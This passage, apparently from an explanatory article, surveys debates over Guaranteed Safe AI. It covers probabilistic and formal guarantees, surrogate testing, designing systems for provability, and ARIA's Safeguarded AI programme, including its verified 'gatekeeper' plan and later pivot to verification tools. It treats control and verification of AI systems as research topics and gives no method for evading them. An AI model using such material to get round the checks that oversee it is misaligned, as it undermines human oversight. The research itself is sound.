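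The two sides are closer than they first appear. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts several kinds of guarantee, including limits on a probability and calculations that approach the right answer as computing time increases. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be used alongside other methods. Barez and colleagues regard interpretability as one of several layers of defence, not a guarantee by itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guarantees that hold with a stated probability or for only some parts of a system.

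The remaining disagreement is largely about which claims need a sound relation between the surrogate and the original. Agreement on sampled inputs cannot show that the original never fails, and it does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs. It can support a limit on the failure rate when conditions are stable and the people affected can tolerate some failures. Requiring a proof in such cases could mean ignoring good evidence because better evidence is unavailable.

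Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by building systems that are easier to verify. In the comments on Dickson's post, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems with proofs in mind instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter responds that this works for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

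ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme based on these ideas. The original 2024 plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that AI was advancing faster than expected, so the programme would improve its general verification tools instead of developing specialised AI to use them. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still need to check carefully.
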